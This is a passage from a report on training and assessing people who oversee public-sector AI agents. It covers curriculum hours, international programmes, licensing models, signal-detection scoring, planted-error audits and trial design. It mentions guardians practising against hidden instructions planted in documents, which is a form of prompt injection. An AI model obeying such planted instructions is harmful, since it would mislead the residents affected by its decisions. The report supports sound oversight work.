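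| | All citizens | Assigned overseers, in addition | Technical guardians, in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Needed before starting* | Nothing | Can do the job without AI | Programming and basic statistics |
| Rules of the work that the AI does | – | 4 hours | 25 hours |
| Checking outputs against their sources | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| How AI systems work and go wrong | 6 | 3 | 120 |
| Environment | 2 | – | 5 |
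| Setting limits, stopping a system, reporting a fault | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| Law, civic procedure and the role-play | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Supervised work on real systems | – | 8 | 240 |
| **Total** | **20** | **32** | **500** |
| *Renewal* | A short update every few years | One day a year, and after any major update to the system | One week a year, and a test on each new kind of system |

Pupils study errors before theory because encountering AI failures in practice helped the Berlin students more than a warning alone. An explanation of how a model works also means more to someone who has just watched one lose half of a letter. Officers start with the housing rules because the checking drill depends on them.

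The environmental hours come after the technical ones because pupils can't estimate an agent's electricity use until they know that it calls a model many times. Pupils spend one hour on that estimate and the other checking an AI-written survey of trees. Overseers get no further environmental hours, since there is no evidence that these would help them find errors. The role-play comes near the end because it draws on everything before it.

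In ten hours of checking, an officer can work through about 60 practice files at ten minutes each, including feedback. During the eight hours of supervised work, the officer decides real cases and a colleague rechecks every one. More hours alone would not guarantee success, since planted errors still misled the doctors in Lahore after 20 hours of training.

Technical content takes up 6 of the citizens' 20 hours. *AI Literacy for All* gives it a similar share, 24 of the 76 units in the full curriculum. A school with only ten hours could spend three on checking, three on how systems fail, and four on reporting faults and asking for a review.

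### How the hours compare with real programmes

*China* has no single national minimum. Since September 2025, the city of Beijing has required more than 1,400 schools to teach at least eight class hours of AI a year (Zou, 2025, *Beijing makes AI education compulsory in public schools*). The Australian Department of Education's *China's approach to AI Education in Schools (Year 1-12)* (2025) gives the minimum in Guangdong province as six hours a year in grades 1 to 4, ten in grades 5 to 9, and an hour every two weeks in grades 10 and 11. Shanghai requires 30 hours a year, according to Reuters' *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*.

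A Chinese class hour usually lasts 40 or 45 minutes, so three years of Beijing's minimum add up to 16 to 18 full hours. The 20-hour citizens' course would take slightly more than that, but in Shanghai it would fit into one year. Whether 20 hours is realistic therefore depends on the place.

Beijing's lessons cover understanding AI, using it, and ethics. China's Ministry of Education followed with a national framework on 30 November 2026, which groups 12 indicators of AI literacy under values, knowledge, skills and thinking (Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026)). Some of the framework is close to oversight, since lower secondary pupils should be able to judge the sources and factual basis of AI-generated content and spot inaccuracies, according to CNA's *'Tech for good': China launches nationwide AI education campaign in schools*.

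Little is known about what pupils learn. Shortly before the framework appeared, Reuters found hardly any agreement in China on what AI literacy means or how to measure it. Beijing officials report that AI applications have reached 87.7 percent of the city's schools (Yang, 2026, *Beijing schools drive AI integration in education*), but this figure measures the spread of the tools. Reuters also cites a study of nearly 27,000 Chinese teenagers in which those who took up AI had homework scores 18 percent higher and monthly exam scores 20 percent lower within six months. The study can't establish cause, and it concerns pupils' use of AI rather than lessons about it.

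*Elements of AI* is a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor launched in 2018. Aschemann's *Open Online Course Elements of AI* reports that more than 2 million people from over 170 countries have registered. Finnish colleges give two credits for the course, as KAMK's *Elements of AI* shows. Two credits nominally represent 50 to 60 hours of study, about as long as the housing officer's whole route.

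FCAI's *Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries* reports a completion rate of 15.9 percent in 2021. If that rate still holds, about 320,000 of the 2 million people who registered have finished the course. That is impressive for a voluntary course, and about 2 percent of Finland's population had completed it by 2021. But a country that relied on it to reach all citizens would miss nearly everyone.

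Jamk, another Finnish college, lists the course's topics as running from problem solving and machine learning to neural networks and the implications of AI. These would cover much of the technical row in the timetable but not the rows on stopping a system or reporting a fault. Learners get the certificate by doing 90 percent of the exercises and getting half of them right, so earning it is little evidence that someone could oversee a system. Governments have still found the material useful for their staff. In Czechia, 120 employees of five ministries and other public bodies have taken training based on it (*Interest in AI in Czechia Remains Strong*).

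AI Leap, Estonia's programme for upper secondary schools, has no set hours because teachers and students decide how much to use it. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes a pilot year with all 154 upper secondary schools, about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. Students get ITI, an app based on ChatGPT that asks them questions instead of giving them answers.

In August 2026 the programme's head, Ivo Visak, reported in *enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru* that about 12,500 students had opened accounts and that 4,000 to 5,700 had used the app each month that spring. Students gave it an average rating of 3.07 out of 5, and their most common complaint was that it asked too many questions. Visak wrote that the data did not yet show that ITI had improved learning. A randomised trial should give the first answers at the end of 2026. By November about 3,200 students were using the app each week, roughly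 one in six of those with a licence, and some told reporters they preferred ordinary ChatGPT because it answers faster (ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform*).

The Finnish and Estonian figures suggest that many people will skip demanding work if it is optional. The citizens' course should therefore take place in lesson time, and officers should do their practice files during paid hours. Lesson time is also better because a pupil working at home could ask a chatbot to find the planted errors.

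### Reactor operators and jurors as models for guardians

The school programmes are no guide to the last column of the timetable. A technical guardian's report could stop a system that thousands of people depend on, so somebody has to decide who may do this job and for how long. The licensing of nuclear reactor operators and the use of lay jurors are two very different models for this decision, and nobody appears to have tested either on people who oversee AI.

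*Subpart F—Licenses*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), contains the American rules for operators. A licence covers one plant and only the controls listed on it. It expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the employer. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty.

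Operators also retrain continuously, in cycles of up to two years that include a written exam and an annual operating test. They practise some emergencies every year, such as a coolant leak or a loss of electrical power, and others every two years. They can do much of this on a simulator that closely resembles their own control room. Under the rules for newer reactors, those who fail the two-yearly exam must leave duty until they retrain and pass a retake (eCFR).

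Preparing a juror takes hours. In England and Wales, a court summons people at random from the electoral register and removes anyone with a connection to the case. The judge explains the law and the jurors' task. Each side presents its evidence, including expert testimony if the subject is technical, and the other side can challenge it. The jurors reach a verdict in private without giving reasons, and their service often ends within two weeks.

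| | Reactor operator | Juror |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The job needs years of experience and detailed knowledge of one plant. | Ordinary judgement is enough if others explain the evidence and test it in the open. |
| Independence | The operator works for the plant. Protection comes from a regulator that approves the training and can run its own exam. | Jurors have no stake in the outcome and no career that depends on it. |
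| Rotation | Staying is an advantage, and too little time at the controls suspends the right to use them. | Leaving is an advantage, since nobody has time to grow close to either side. |

Guardians need expertise more like the operator's than the juror's. A juror could understand a clear account of how the housing agent lost page two but probably couldn't find the fault in a log of 40,000 steps. The operator's requirements for recent practice and regular emergency drills also suit guardians well. A guardian could practice handling a hidden instruction in a document every year, and rarer faults every second year.

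The six-year licence applies less well to AI, because a supplier can replace the model inside an agent overnight, while a reactor's basic design changes slowly. Reactor operators must keep up with changes to their plant's design, and for AI this requirement matters more than the expiry date. The timetable therefore schedules renewal around updates as well as fixed dates.

A public audit body should employ and examine the guardians, so that neither the council nor the supplier decides whether they pass. The nuclear model is weaker on independence. Until 1994, every operator had to pass an exam that the regulator conducted during the six-year licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) dropped this requirement in favour of programmes that the plants run and the regulator approves. That can work where a few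 plants face close inspection, but it would be risky where thousands of organisations use AI and no regulator knows them well.

The jury is the better model for judging what guardians find. Whether 40 misread letters justify suspending the agent is partly a question of values, and residents can answer it after hearing the guardian, the supplier and the head of service. Unlike jurors, the residents should give written reasons, because the council needs to know what to change.

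### A separate subject or lessons across subjects

Schools in Beijing may teach AI as a separate course or within subjects such as science and information technology. Zou describes an arrangement that does both. Pupils in grade 7 take an information technology course that covers AI for one semester, then use AI in projects in other subjects in grades 8 and 9. A national plan from April 2026 also calls for both approaches, according to Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026).

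The combination suits oversight. A separate block of about eight hours makes one teacher responsible for the basics, which departments might otherwise leave to each other. The other 12 hours belong in existing subjects, because finding an error takes knowledge of the subject. A history class can check an AI account of an event it has just studied, a maths class can compare results between groups, and a citizenship class can write the request for a review. The school should record who teaches what, so that pupils don't miss a skill such as writing fault reports because each department assumes another is covering it.

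### Who should take the course, and how often

All pupils should take the 20 hours, since anyone may face a decision that AI has shaped. Only people whose jobs require the overseers' hours should take them, and they should do so before they start approving an agent's work. A council that trained every employee to that level would waste most of the training time, because the practice files concern one system.

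Only guardians need to be selected. A public body could set an open test in which candidates look for faults in an unfamiliar system, and admit people with or without a degree. After 500 hours of training, or about 14 weeks full-time, those admitted would be junior members of an audit team. By comparison, ARENA spends four to five weeks on machine learning engineering alone.

Renewal matters most for overseers and guardians, whose systems change and whose skills fade without practice. The officer's yearly day should cover new faults and rules, in addition to regular work without the agent. For citizens, compulsory renewal would be hard to enforce and probably not worth the trouble. They could learn about new rights from a two-hour library session or a short guide sent with a council tax bill.

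### Who trains the teachers

Estonia prepared its teachers first. Teachers had access to the paid versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025, about five months before students received ITI, and met in groups at their schools to compare what worked. Apolitical reports that 71 percent had activated their accounts by March 2026, up from 59 percent in December. This is good progress, given that 47 percent of teachers said in an autumn 2024 survey that they had not used AI in their work (Sutrop, in *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom*). Head teachers lead the work in each school, and nine regional managers organise seminars (Euronews, 2026).

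An account is only a start. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* reports Visak's observation that students can already recognise the poor AI material that some teachers produce in a hurry. A teacher who can't see the faults in an AI-written worksheet is poorly prepared to teach a class to find them.

Teachers should therefore take the citizens' course themselves before they teach it, working with material from their own subject that contains planted errors. Each school could send two teachers to a central course and have them train the rest. For Estonia's 154 upper secondary schools, this would mean 308 teachers, or 13 groups of about 24. The trainers should include someone who handles complaints for a public body, because few teachers or engineers know what happens to a request for a review. In the officers' course, an experienced officer should teach the rules and the practice files,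 and the supplier's engineer should explain the logs.

Time is likely to be the main obstacle. AI Leap commissioned a risk analysis from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, and the risks it lists include a heavier workload and fatigue with change. A Chinese education researcher quoted by CNA says universal AI education by 2030 will be difficult, partly because AI teachers are in short supply. A ministry can reduce the burden by supplying finished lessons, including the faulty outputs and the answers, and by removing something else from the timetable. If it does neither, many schools will probably show a video and record the hours as taught.

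### Guardians as an unaccountable elite

If only a few hundred people understood how to test public AI systems, they would have considerable power. They could go easy on suppliers they hoped to work for, or block useful systems out of caution, and residents would struggle to notice.

Doing without guardians would make this worse, because only the supplier's engineers could then test the agent, and residents have even less control over them. It is better to limit what guardians can decide and let others check their work. Guardians should report and recommend, as Oakland's privacy commission does, while elected councillors decide. Guardians should publish their test cases once the supplier has repaired the faults, so that outsiders can repeat the tests. They should also wait a year or two before taking a job with a company whose system they have tested.

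Rotation helps, but a guardian who leaves a system after three years takes away knowledge of it, the kind of knowledge that the rules for reactor operators are meant to preserve. A council could keep two guardians on each system and replace one at a time.

Suppose a guardian clears the housing agent after testing it on 300 made-up applications. A panel of 12 residents, drawn by lot for that one review, asks how many of the applications included a handwritten letter. None did, although many older applicants send one. The residents don't need to know how to program to ask this, and the guardian has to run more tests before the council renews the contract.

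### Courses that AI companies fund or write

A company that sells an AI system benefits when people learn to use it, but teaching them to find its faults may hurt the company. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia argue that people in Britain have come to rely on technology companies' materials because there are no national programmes, and that these materials can present AI too favourably and turn learners into customers.

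AI Leap shows how close a programme's ties with companies can become. Private partners pay half of its €4 million budget, and OpenAI helped to build the students' app. According to Apolitical, OpenAI is also working with the universities of Tartu and Stanford on the trial that will judge whether the app helps students learn. The head of the student programme told a meeting that AI literacy had mainly meant using the apps well and giving them suitable tasks, Kuulutaja reported in November 2026. Its organisers now want to include the effects of AI on society, the environment and democracy. The early focus on using apps doesn't prove that companies influenced the content, because a programme built around an app would naturally begin by teaching people to use it.

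The Estonians have also taken some sensible precautions. The Tartu analysis warned that an outside provider's app might convey values that conflict with Estonia's, and that the provider might raise its prices. AI Leap has published a summary of these risks on its website. The OpenAI agreement is due to end in February 2027, and AI Leap has put the next contract out to tender on the condition that the new provider does not train models on users' data. Because the foundation can change supplier, it has less reason to avoid offending the current one.

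Company money is acceptable if a public body writes the lessons and chooses the tests. Companies can contribute material nobody else has, such as logs of real failures. The contract should also require at least one exercise on faults in the sponsor's own product. Students in Estonia, for instance, could check ITI's answers on a topic they have just studied and publish the mistakes they find. If a company refuses such an exercise, the school system should look for another sponsor.

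### Unequal schools

Reuters visited a private school in Beijing that charges $39,000 a year, where pupils program humanoid robots and a 13-year-old has built more than 200 apps. It also reported on a school in rural Anhui province with 4,000 pupils, mostly the children of migrant workers, that uses AI-generated lessons because it can't find enough qualified teachers. The Beijing pupils are learning to make AI systems do what they want, while the Anhui pupils depend on AI for their core subjects and may have fewer adults around who would notice its mistakes. If this pattern continues, the people most exposed to automated decisions could be the least able to question them.

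High-stakes exams might widen the gap, because families who could afford tutors would have an advantage. Schools would also teach whatever is easiest to mark. Ningxia and Gansu, two of China's poorer regions, plan to include AI literacy in school entrance exams by 2027, although an education ministry official has cautioned against turning the new framework into exam criteria.

The citizens' course needs little equipment. Xinhua's *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026) describes a primary school in Shenyang whose classrooms share a handful of tablets. When an image generator drew a character named Kitty as a cat instead of a person, an English teacher there used the mistake to explain the limits of machine understanding, a lesson that needed only one screen. The sports centre bill, the doctor's letter and the role-play all work on paper.

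A ministry could send every school the same printed pack, set a minimum number of hours, and give its training places first to schools short of teachers. Estonia included every upper secondary school from the start so that access would not depend on which school a student attended. Guardians are harder to recruit fairly, because they need programming and statistics, which poorer schools often teach badly. A free preparatory course and a wage during the 14 weeks of training would let someone like a housing officer apply. That recruit would already know from experience how the files look when something is missing.

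## Testing whether a person can oversee an AI system

A housing officer can complete all 52 hours of training and still approve a decision based on only half of a doctor's letter. The council therefore needs to test officers before letting them supervise the agent. It could ask them to rate their own AI literacy, quiz them on AI, or give them files with planted errors and count how many they find.

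### Three kinds of test

*Self-rating scales*, on which people mark how well statements about their abilities fit them, are the most common type of test. In a 2024 review, Lintner counted 13 for AI literacy and only three instruments that tested performance. The Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS) gives a total score and scores on nine dimensions. It covers recognising persuasion and managing one's emotions as well as understanding AI.

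Nobody appears to have shown that people with high MAILS scores find more errors in AI work. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), a study of university courses, used MAILS to measure students' self-rated AI literacy, but only the transcripts of their conversations with the AI showed how they used it. Self-ratings also didn't explain why the LLMimic tutorial made people harder to persuade. Teachers can use self-ratings to find out which topics learners feel unsure about, but a council shouldn't use them to decide who may approve files.

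*Knowledge tests* have right and wrong answers. In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) describe a test of 20 multiple-choice questions on generative AI. They began with 25 and dropped five that didn't separate strong students from weak ones well enough. One question is about what to do next with an AI summary of a research paper. About 72 percent of a trial group chose the best option, which is to check the summary against the paper.

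Because some people get answers right by luck, *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025), a later study that used GLAT, corrected the scores for guessing. The usual correction for questions with four options subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer. Someone who guesses on all 20 questions will, on average, get five right and 15 wrong, for a corrected score of zero.

To see what GLAT predicts, Jin and colleagues had 83 students with a background in healthcare interpret charts, first alone and then with a chatbot. Students who scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher on GLAT did 0.22 standard deviations better with the chatbot, after allowing for their chart-reading skill and score without AI. Students' own ratings of their skill with ChatGPT did not predict their results. Chart-reading skill was a somewhat stronger predictor than GLAT, at 0.32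 standard deviations, which fits the other evidence that subject knowledge matters.

However, the chart task didn't measure whether students noticed the chatbot's mistakes. GLAT is also most precise for people with slightly below-average knowledge, so it is better at identifying learners who need help than good overseers. Some of its questions will become outdated. One is about whether a language model is likely to summarise the latest market trends accurately. In 2024 the answer depended on the model's cutoff date, but now it depends more on whether the model can search the web.

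*Planted-error tasks* measure what people do, which matters because overreliance, as Ibrahim and colleagues stress, is a behaviour rather than a feeling or an attitude. The trained doctors in Lahore would probably have done well on a knowledge test, but planted errors still lowered their scores. Nobody seems to have checked whether overseers who score high on these tasks let fewer errors through in their jobs. The case for the tasks depends on how closely they resemble the work, so a test for housing officers should use the council's own forms, rules and time limits.

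| Test | What it measures | What scores have predicted | Sensible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating (MAILS) | What people believe about their abilities | Nothing yet about finding errors | Planning lessons |
| Knowledge test (GLAT) | What people know about AI | Slightly better work with a chatbot | Finding learners who need help |
| Planted errors | What people do with faulty and correct work | Nothing yet about errors missed at work | Deciding who may oversee a system |

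### How well people judge themselves

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each. On average, people got 13.0 right but believed they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone got about 13.7.

Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, but did no better on the problems. The correlation with overestimation was 0.21, so self-rated understanding accounted for about 4 percent of the variation. This correlation may not reflect knowledge of AI, because both measures rely on self-assessment and people who generally think well of themselves would score high on both. Participants also rated their understanding after the problems, when those who thought they had done well may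 have felt more expert.

The first experiment compared AI users only with an earlier sample. In a second experiment, with 452 people, the researchers added a group without AI and promised participants a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. People with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 points and people without it by 3.9. This result doesn't support the headline of Aalto University's article about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

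People's confidence in single answers was also a weak guide to whether those answers were right. ChatGPT users gave a right answer a higher confidence rating than one of their own wrong answers about 62 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent.

Whether people overestimate or underestimate their own ability depends on the task. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-point final test and guessed 0.5 to 0.9 points too low on average. Overconfidence can also lead people to use AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaole He and colleagues in which people who overestimated their own competence tended to reject good AI advice.

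*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, most of which used objective tests of AI knowledge with 17 or 25 questions. People who knew less about AI were generally more open to using it. For example, students with lower scores were more willing to use it for their assignments. Most people expect the opposite, including all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company.

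Tully and colleagues explain that people who know little about AI are more open to it because it seems magical to them. They are more likely to feel awe when AI does something that seems to need human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny. They were more open to AI even though they thought it less capable and less ethical. When a task didn't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more about AI were more open to it.

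A manager who picks the most enthusiastic volunteers to oversee AI could therefore choose those who know least about it. This is less likely for a housing agent, because applying allocation rules seems to require logic more than feeling. These studies also didn't measure whether people accept AI's errors, which is different from being open to AI.

### What PISA 2029 will measure

The largest planned test in this area is part of PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds. ACER, an Australian research organisation, will run the 2029 round in more than 90 countries and economies. Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, set out the first draft of its Media and AI Literacy assessment. They define this literacy as the competences people need to engage "effectively, ethically and responsibly" with digital content, media platforms and AI systems. There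 are five competences:

- reflecting and acting ethically and responsibly
- accessing and using content and tools
- analysing and evaluating
- participating and collaborating
- creating

According to the slide deck *PISA 2029 Media and AI Literacy Assessment*, pupils will have an hour for the test and six minutes for a questionnaire about themselves. The expert group recommends spending a quarter of the test time on analysing and evaluating and another quarter on creating.

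Short tasks might ask pupils to identify AI-generated images or say when they would use a chatbot. Longer tasks take place in a simulated computer environment. In the worked example, the pupil plays a journalist whose manager sends a trending news story through a chat tool. The pupil looks for other sources in a simulated browser, judges whether the story is accurate, partially accurate or inaccurate, and replies with links and evidence.

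The draft describes low, intermediate and high levels for each competence. The OECD will revise these levels after a pilot and a field trial. At the high level of analysing and evaluating, for instance, pupils seek out varied, credible sources and take account of their own confirmation bias. Individual tasks do not have a marking scheme yet. The longer tasks will need rules for scoring what pupils do along the way, such as which pages they open, as well as their final answers.

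The sample tasks leave out several oversight skills. Pupils don't set limits for an AI agent, stop a system that is already running, or look for changes in its results over time. They also don't report faults to anyone who could correct them, although the draft mentions deciding "whether to speak up when something feels off". The news task comes close to comparing an output with its source, but it gives pupils one story rather than a long queue of mostly sound items.

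The test might also reward indiscriminate suspicion, because the draft urges pupils to approach media messages with scepticism. In one proposed task, pupils decide whether to question a piece of content, look for other views or accept it as safe. If enough of the content is sound, this task could guard against the problem by revealing pupils who distrust everything.

### Counting hits and false alarms together

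Suppose that before a course, a learner gets the same results as the housing officer did earlier, flagging 30 of 50 wrong decisions and 95 of 950 correct ones. After the course, the learner checks another 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and flags 40 of the wrong ones and 285 of the correct ones.

| Measure | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Wrong decisions flagged ÷ all wrong decisions | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
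| False-alarm rate | Correct decisions flagged ÷ all correct decisions | 95 ÷ 950 = 10% | 285 ÷ 950 = 30% |
| Share of flags that are right | Wrong decisions flagged ÷ all flags | 30 ÷ 125 = 24% | 40 ÷ 325 = 12% |
| Sensitivity index, d′ | z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) | 0.253 + 1.282 = 1.535 | 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.366 |

A course provider could truthfully advertise that the learner now catches a third more errors, without mentioning that the learner also raises three times as many false alarms and that only about one flag in eight is right.

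The *sensitivity index*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a learner can tell wrong decisions from correct ones, separately from how willing the learner is to flag. It assumes that every file looks suspicious to some degree and that the learner flags those above a personal threshold. The degree of suspicion varies among both correct and wrong files, but its average is higher for the wrong ones. The index is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. A learner who flags wrong and correct files equally often has a d′ of zero.

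The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, because half the curve lies below its middle, and z(84%) is about 1. Spreadsheets calculate it with NORM.S.INV. The method assumes that both groups of files follow bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true of real files. Because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, examiners usually add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of files before calculating each rate.

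Here d′ fell by 0.17. With only 50 wrong decisions in each set, that could easily be due to chance, so the learner probably didn't get worse at telling the files apart. But there is no sign of improvement, and the learner just became more willing to flag files. Before the course, the learner could have reached a hit rate of about 84 percent at the same d′ by lowering the threshold until 30 percent of correct files were flagged. If the hit rate had reached 80 percent while false alarms stayed at 10 percent, d′ would have risen to about 2.1.

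### Setting a pass mark

The council may still need the learner to be more suspicious. They now miss 10 fewer errors but raise 190 more false alarms, so the change is worthwhile if a miss does more than 19 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Suppose the council decides that a miss is as bad as 30 false alarms, counting the harm to the household and the work of correcting the mistake. It can then give each learner 1 penalty point for each false alarm and 30 for each miss.

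| Result on 1,000 decisions | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Flags everything | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Learner before the course | 20 | 95 | 695 |
| Learner after the course | 10 | 285 | 585 |
| Hit rate 80%, false alarms 10% | 10 | 95 | 395 |

Anyone who costs more than 950 should fail, because the council would do better to recheck every file. For a stricter standard, it could have experienced officers take the same test. If their average cost is 600, a learner passes when 1,500 × (1 − hit rate) + 950 × false-alarm rate is no more than 600. The hit rate a learner needs then depends on the false-alarm rate:

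| False-alarm rate | Hit rate needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
| 20% | 73% |
| 30% | 79% |

The learner fails before the course and narrowly passes after it. The council can reasonably let this person supervise the agent, but it might have got the same result without the course by telling officers to flag more files.

The ratio of 30 is a judgement about values, so the councillors should set it openly. Officers can also apply it to single files by flagging any with more than a 1 in 31 chance of being wrong. Among 31 files at that threshold, flagging them all would cause 30 false alarms on average, and approving them all would cause one miss, which is equally bad. For routine files, where a miss might be only three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 1 in 4.

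Short tests often pass or fail the wrong learners. Suppose a test has 20 planted errors and learners must find at least 14 to pass. About 9 percent of learners who find 80 percent of errors over the long run would fail by chance, and about 25 percent of those who find 60 percent would pass. With 60 planted errors and a pass mark of 42, about 2 percent of the first group would fail and 7 percent of the second would pass. But at four minutes a file, a test with 60 wrong files and 60 correct ones takes eight hours.

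### Planting errors on the job

An exam in which half the files are wrong may also overstate how well people catch errors. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people who searched images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. In the housing office, about one file in 20 is wrong, so officers may miss a larger share of the errors at their desks than in the exam.

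Airports deal with both problems by testing staff as they work. Most screeners never see a real bomb, so software known as threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener that the threat was fake if they flagged the bag, or that they missed it if they let the bag through. The software records each result, so managers can see who needs more training and which threats people overlook.

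The housing service could copy this by slipping old, closed files into an officer's daily queue, with new names and a planted error in the agent's recommendation. Some precautions are necessary:

- The software must block any letter from a planted file, and nobody should alter a real applicant's file.
- The officer should learn the truth straight after deciding.
- Managers should tell officers about the scheme and roughly how often planted files appear.
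- Someone has to add new files regularly, because officers will start to recognise the old ones.

Bainbridge objected that artificial failures would make operators stop trusting the machine. Telling officers at once that an error was planted should reduce this problem, since they can then distinguish it from the agent's own errors. The council should still try the scheme with a few officers first.

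Checking one planted file every two working days would take an officer about 40 minutes a month. An officer who finds eight of the ten files planted in the first month could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent. Finding 96 of 120 over a year would narrow that range to between 72 and 86 percent. One bad month is therefore too little evidence to discipline an officer, but a team of 12 would produce 120 results in a month, enough to show whether the team's overall hit rate is falling. Managers can measure the false-alarm rate from ordinary work, because someone looks into every flagged file anyway.

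### Testing intervention, confidence and speed

To test whether learners can stop an agent as well as flag a file, an examiner could run a simulated agent that sends a letter every two minutes and, after the tenth file, starts to drop second pages. The examiner counts the faulty letters sent before the learner stops the agent. A learner who takes 14 minutes lets about seven through. Learners should also earn marks for checking that the agent has stopped and for telling someone who can repair the fault. In another version, the agent should work perfectly, and learners who stop it should lose marks.

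Confidence should be scored separately, since most of the programmers who missed silent errors felt sure of their work. After each file, the learner writes down the probability that the agent is wrong. The examiner subtracts this from 1 if the agent was wrong, or from 0 if it was right, and squares the result. An answer of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the agent was wrong and 0.81 if it was right, and a lower average is better. If half the files are wrong, a learner who writes 50 percent every time will score 0.25, so anyone with a higher average would have done better by doing the same. Officers with good scores can safely use their doubts to decide which files need a second reader.

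The software should also record how long learners spend on each file and which pages they open. An approval after ten seconds is suspicious if the file has an unopened attachment, but a slow decision isn't necessarily a careful one. Testing the same learner with and without the four-minute limit is more informative. A learner who finds 80 percent of errors without the limit and 50 percent with it knows how to check, and needs more practice or a lighter workload. One who finds 50 percent both times needs more teaching.

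## Judging whether the programme works and is worth its cost

Even if every housing officer passes the test after 52 hours of training, the council still doesn't know whether fewer applicants end up in the wrong band, or whether spending the money on something else could have prevented more errors. There seems to be no published evaluation of a whole programme of this kind, so the design below borrows from trials in education and medicine.

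### The chain from lesson to reduced harm

The evaluator should first list the steps that lead from a lesson to a household getting the right flat, and choose a measure for each step.

| Step | Measure |
|---|---|
| Officers learn how the agent fails | Short quiz |
| They find planted errors in a test | Hit rate and false-alarm rate |
| They find errors in daily work | Results on planted files in the queue |
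| They correct the file and report the fault | Records of overrides and fault reports |
| Someone with authority removes the cause | Days until repair, and number of repeat errors |
| Fewer households suffer a wrong decision | Independent recheck of a random sample of closed cases |

Some of the benefit measured in a test is lost at each step before it reaches applicants. Suppose the course lets officers find eight more of the agent's 50 monthly errors under test conditions. At their desks, they might find six of those eight and correct five. If one of the five applicants affected would have won a review anyway, the course spares four applicants a wrong decision each month.

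The measures also show which step is failing. If officers report more faults but the agent keeps making the same mistakes, nobody is acting on the reports, and more lessons for officers won't help.

The council also has to decide how much to expect of its overseers. Gaube and colleagues list three aims, from easiest to hardest. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails. *Error detection* means finding bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. *Synergy* means the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone. A council that promised synergy would therefore probably fail to deliver it, and error detection is a more sensible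 goal for a first course.

### Choosing a comparison group

The council should draw lots to choose half the officers for training now, and train the rest after the last test. Until then, the waiting officers' scores show what would have happened without the course. Comparing officers' scores before and after the course isn't enough, because the supplier may have updated the agent in the meantime and officers gain experience with or without lessons.

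The waiting officers should get a one-page warning about the agent's known faults. Otherwise a good result might only show that officers do better when warned, which takes five minutes rather than the programme's 52 hours.

In schools, the evaluator should randomly assign whole classes to take the course or not, because classmates share a teacher and talk to each other. Officers in the same office also talk, and if those who took the course pass on what they learned to untrained colleagues, the course will look less effective than it is.

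The evaluator should also name the main measure in advance. If a useless course is tested on ten unrelated measures, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a "significant" result.

### New systems, later dates and real work

The test should include errors and systems that the learners have never seen. For example, officers trained on the housing agent could check a parking-permit agent's work using a one-page summary of the permit rules. The evaluator should report these results separately from results on familiar errors, since an average could hide a complete failure to apply the training to new cases.

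Everyone should take a second test six months later, with new files. Half the learners should get file set A first and set B later, and the other half the reverse, in case one set is easier. The evaluator should try to retest people who have changed jobs, because if only the keenest learners return, the course's effects will seem to last longer than they do. The evaluator should also count everyone in their original group, including those who skipped lessons.

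Meanwhile, the council should track what officers do at work. A count of overrides is hard to interpret because a fall could mean that the agent has improved or that officers have stopped looking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests better signs of trouble, such as reviews getting shorter while approval rates stay the same, or reviewers no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. It also warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Managers need only team totals for the evaluation.

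### How many learners the trial needs

Suppose untrained pupils catch 40 percent of planted errors, and the trial should be able to detect a rise to 55 percent. The evaluator has to choose two more figures:

- The *significance level* is the chance of a false positive. At 5 percent, a course with no effect would still produce a "significant" difference in one trial out of 20.
- *Power* is the chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. At 80 percent, one trial in five would miss a true rise from 40 to 55 percent.

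The number of judgements needed in each group is then:

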